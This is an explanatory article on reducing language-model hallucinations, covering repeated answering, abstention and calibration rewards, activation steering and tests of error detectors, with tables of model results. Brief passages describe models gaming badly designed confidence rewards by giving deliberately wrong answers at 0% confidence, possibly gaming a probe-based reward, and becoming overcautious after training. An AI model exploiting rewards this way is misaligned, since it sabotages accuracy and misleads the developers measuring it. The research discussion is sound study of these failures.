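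An application can decline to answer when the entropy is above a threshold. Huang describes related methods that use questions with known answers to choose the threshold, so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. That guarantee holds only if users ask similar questions.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats every time. Ten answers that all give 3 May as someone's date of birth have an entropy of zero even if the date is wrong. Huang makes the same point about models that write questions to check their own drafts, because the checks draw on the same stored knowledge as the drafts. A system that looks for outside evidence on each claim avoids this problem but depends on the quality of its search.

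Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler version of repeated asking on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. A model that picked a birthday at random would give matching answers once in 365 attempts, while one with the 5–3–2 split in the table would give them 38% of the time.

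The researchers published each model's accuracy and its score with one point deducted for each error. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, two answers | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

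Answering twice removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only a third of Claude's. Claude had already abstained on about a third of the questions when asked only once, compared with 1–7% for the others. It may have declined the questions on which its answers would have varied most, leaving errors that it was more likely to repeat.

The extra answers also cost money. *Reproducing the experiments*, the page that accompanies the code, puts the total cost of the experiments at $2,778.56, including grading. Each model answered every question under five sets of instructions, so two answers and a comparison cost from about 0.7 cents per question for Claude to 4.4 cents for Grok. The same page lists OpenAI's model as GPT-5.2, but the published article calls it GPT-5.

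### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also teach a model to abstain, which avoids sampling extra answers for each question. They need a large set of questions with known answers, and they must reward abstention differently from error.

*TruthRL* (2025) uses a simple rule of this kind:

reward = 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer

During training, the model writes several responses to the same question, and the algorithm reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If r of n responses are right and w are wrong, the average reward is (r − w)/n. Abstaining earns zero, which is above the average when wrong answers outnumber right ones.

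Suppose two of eight responses are right, five are wrong and one is an abstention. The average reward is −0.375, so the algorithm reinforces the abstention, though less than the right answers. If five are right and two are wrong, the average is +0.375 and the algorithm discourages abstaining. The rule therefore pushes the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labeling those questions in advance.

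If only right answers are rewarded, an abstention scores the same as an error. When a group of responses includes a right answer, the algorithm discourages abstentions and errors equally. Otherwise all the responses score the same, and the model learns nothing from them. In the *TruthRL* experiments, this kind of reward soon reduced abstention to almost zero, while the three-way reward preserved it. Even with the three-way reward, abstention became less common in groups that contained a right answer, so the model had evidently not just learned to decline everything.

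This result supports the theoretical argument that grading can teach models to guess, because the researchers changed the reward during training and observed the effect on abstention. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from grading.

Training can also make a model too cautious. Cheang and colleagues found that, after training, LLaMA-3-8B declined to answer almost three in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

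### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can give an answer along with the probability that the answer is right, so the reader can decide whether to trust it. Without special training, models often give inaccurate probabilities. Kim and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, and found that models from several families gave high scores to wrong answers.

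*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduces a reward for honest confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right:

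| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

The model scores highest on average by stating 30%. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p scores p² on average. This average rises with p, so the scoring also rewards giving the answer most likely to be right.

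In the experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and the new reward improved it. The paper also reports that accuracy and calibration improved when the researchers sampled several answers and gave more weight to those with higher stated confidence.

Small changes to the rule can create a perverse incentive. If the penalty is doubled, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average. The model could score zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. This beats an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. A logarithmic penalty creates a similar problem, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out.

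Models do exploit such rules. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several and found that badly designed ones reduced accuracy mainly on harder questions. This is to be expected, because exploiting these rules increases the reward only when an honest answer is unlikely to be right. Other rules made models too confident or too cautious.

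*CalibraRL* (2026) closes the loophole by capping the reward for a wrong answer at −1, regardless of confidence. The method is for models that use retrieval. It combines a confidence penalty with a reward for abstaining that depends on how reliable the model's other answers to the same question are.

Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Its warnings help only if people read them or if an application hides answers below some level of confidence. If a model guesses a birthday at random, its accurate confidence would be about 0.3%, and most users would probably rather see "I don't know".

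### Reading and changing internal activity

The probes and steering experiments on small models suggest two more remedies: warning users when a model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually accompanies errors, and changing that activity before the model answers. Huang classified 48 of the 116 works as methods that act on internal activity, 29 of them from 2026, but Huang chose to emphasize this approach.

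In a typical method, the steering vector is the average difference between a model's internal activity when it processes true statements and when it processes false ones. This requires no further training, but it does require suitable examples and access to the model's internal activity, and users of most commercial chatbots have neither.

Such a vector may merely correlate with true statements, so Huang recommends testing it on paraphrases and on statements with reversed labels. Researchers also need to check what else the vector changes, because adding it in one layer can alter attention in later layers and so change parts of the answer that were already correct.

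Another method, DoLa, compares predictions from different layers of the model and favors words that become more probable in later ones. This may help if the model retrieves the right fact in those layers. But a wrong word can also become more probable there, and the comparison alone can't distinguish it from a right one.

Developers could also use a probe's reading as a reward in training, but the model might then learn to change the activity the probe reads and keep making the same errors.

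### Stating the penalty in the question

The easiest remedy is to tell the model the penalty for a mistake. Kalai and colleagues added a scoring rule, which they call an "open rubric", to each SimpleQA question. For example, the rule might give abstaining half the credit of a right answer, which creates the same incentive as deducting one point for an error.

These are the average scores with a one-point penalty. A program that always abstained would score zero.

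| Model | One answer, rule unstated | One answer, rule stated | Two answers, rule unstated | Two answers, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For Grok and Claude, stating the rule helped about as much as answering twice and took far less compute. Answering twice was clearly better for Gemini and GPT-5. Every model did best when the two methods were combined.

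The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero with penalties of three and nine points when they answered once. With a penalty of three, that means they gave fewer than three right answers for each wrong one, even though the question included an instruction to answer only above 75% confidence.

Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to see which kind of test would encourage developers to adopt a remedy. Answering twice lowered Gemini's ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason to reject it. When the question stated a one-point penalty, answering twice raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. When the questions stated the scoring rules, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero.

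The researchers changed the remedy for the test with a penalty of zero, which makes that result less impressive. Abstaining can't improve a score that doesn't penalize errors, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. This raised accuracy by one or two points. With a one-point penalty, answering twice improved every model's score even when the scoring rule was unstated. The incentive to adopt the remedy therefore comes mainly from penalizing errors. Stating the rule lets a model adjust its caution to the size of the penalty.

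Users rarely attach a scoring rule to a question, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without one are closer to ordinary use. An application could add one automatically, with a high penalty for medical questions and a low one for pub quizzes. The experiment suggests that the model would respond to the rule but still guess too often when the penalty was high.

### Which errors the remedies miss

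Researchers usually test a remedy on all wrong answers together. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, separating the wrong answers into the three categories from their rephrasing test. These are semantic illusions, which some rewording of the question corrects; confabulations, which no rewording corrects; and expressed uncertainty.

The table gives average results for methods that rely on signs of uncertainty, such as hedging, disagreement between answers or internal activity. As before, the researchers labeled the errors with and without the instruction that allowed "I don't know".

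| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, answer-only labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

These methods corrected almost no confabulations. They did much better on semantic illusions, where the model can give the right answer. The methods were given only the original question, and several didn't use rephrasing, so the way the researchers defined the categories doesn't fully explain this gap.

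Only the methods that add outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. That figure seems low compared with the gains from web search on SimpleQA, but it doesn't measure what a good search engine could achieve, because one of the three methods in this group edits facts stored in the weights and another passes evidence from a large model to a small one. These methods also intervened about equally often on all three kinds of error, though rephrasing the question could have fixed many of the semantic illusions with less effort.

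Different signals worked best for different errors. Methods that look for doubt in a model's words were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations. Methods that read the model's internal activity were best at detecting confabulations, and methods that compare several answers corrected the most semantic illusions. These rankings are tentative because each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group.

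Kim and colleagues also conclude that many "hallucination detectors" mostly detect expressed uncertainty. With the answer-only labels, the detectors gave answers that expressed uncertainty an average hallucination score of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. Their conclusion is plausible, because doubt is easiest to detect when the model states it. If a test counts "I don't know" as an error, a detector gets credit for flagging uncertainty that the reader can already see.

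However, a question can get that label even if the model confidently answered it as originally worded. Allowing the model to say "I don't know" changed the label on most of the confabulations, but the detectors still examined the same answers. Some of the flagged answers must therefore have been confident errors, which a detector should flag.

The detectors worked best on errors where the model would express doubt if invited to. They missed half of the errors that the model maintained even then, but these made up only 4% of all errors in the two small models tested. The share of errors missed also varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points.

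### Wrong answers avoided per right answer lost

Abstention methods are easier to compare by how many wrong answers they avoid for each right answer they lose. The table gives this ratio for answering twice and for two examples of learned abstention. The GPT-5-mini figure compares the model's normal SimpleQA results with its results when told always to guess, which raised its share of wrong answers to 76.7%. The LLaMA-3-8B figure applies the results of Cheang and colleagues' abstention training to the mix of answers the model gave before training.

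The last column gives the ratio for a model that abstains at random. Random abstention removes right and wrong answers in proportion to how common they are, so this ratio looks better for a model that makes more errors.

| Method | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions | Wrong avoided per right lost | The same ratio for random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
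| Answering twice, Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Answering twice, GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Answering twice, Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Answering twice, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Normal abstention, GPT-5-mini | 6 | 56 | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| Abstention training, LLaMA-3-8B | 8 | 52 | 6.2 | 2.5 |

GPT-5-mini had the best ratio, but also the most errors to remove. Its abstentions were about 2.7 times as effective as random ones, and LLaMA's about 2.5 times. Answering twice was almost five times as effective as random abstention for Gemini and GPT-5. Claude's ratio is the least certain because the published scores are rounded, so it could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 5.

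Whether a ratio is good enough depends on the use. With Gemini's ratio of 1.9, answering twice is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true of a legal citation but may not be of a suggestion the user can check in seconds.

Search doesn't fit in the table because it can add right answers as well as remove wrong ones. On SimpleQA, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 52 points, which no abstention method can do. Search can't find a great-grandmother's birthday recorded only in an offline parish register. When a search finds nothing, the model still has to abstain, so a system with search also needs training like that in *TruthRL* or *CalibraRL*, or a check on its answers.
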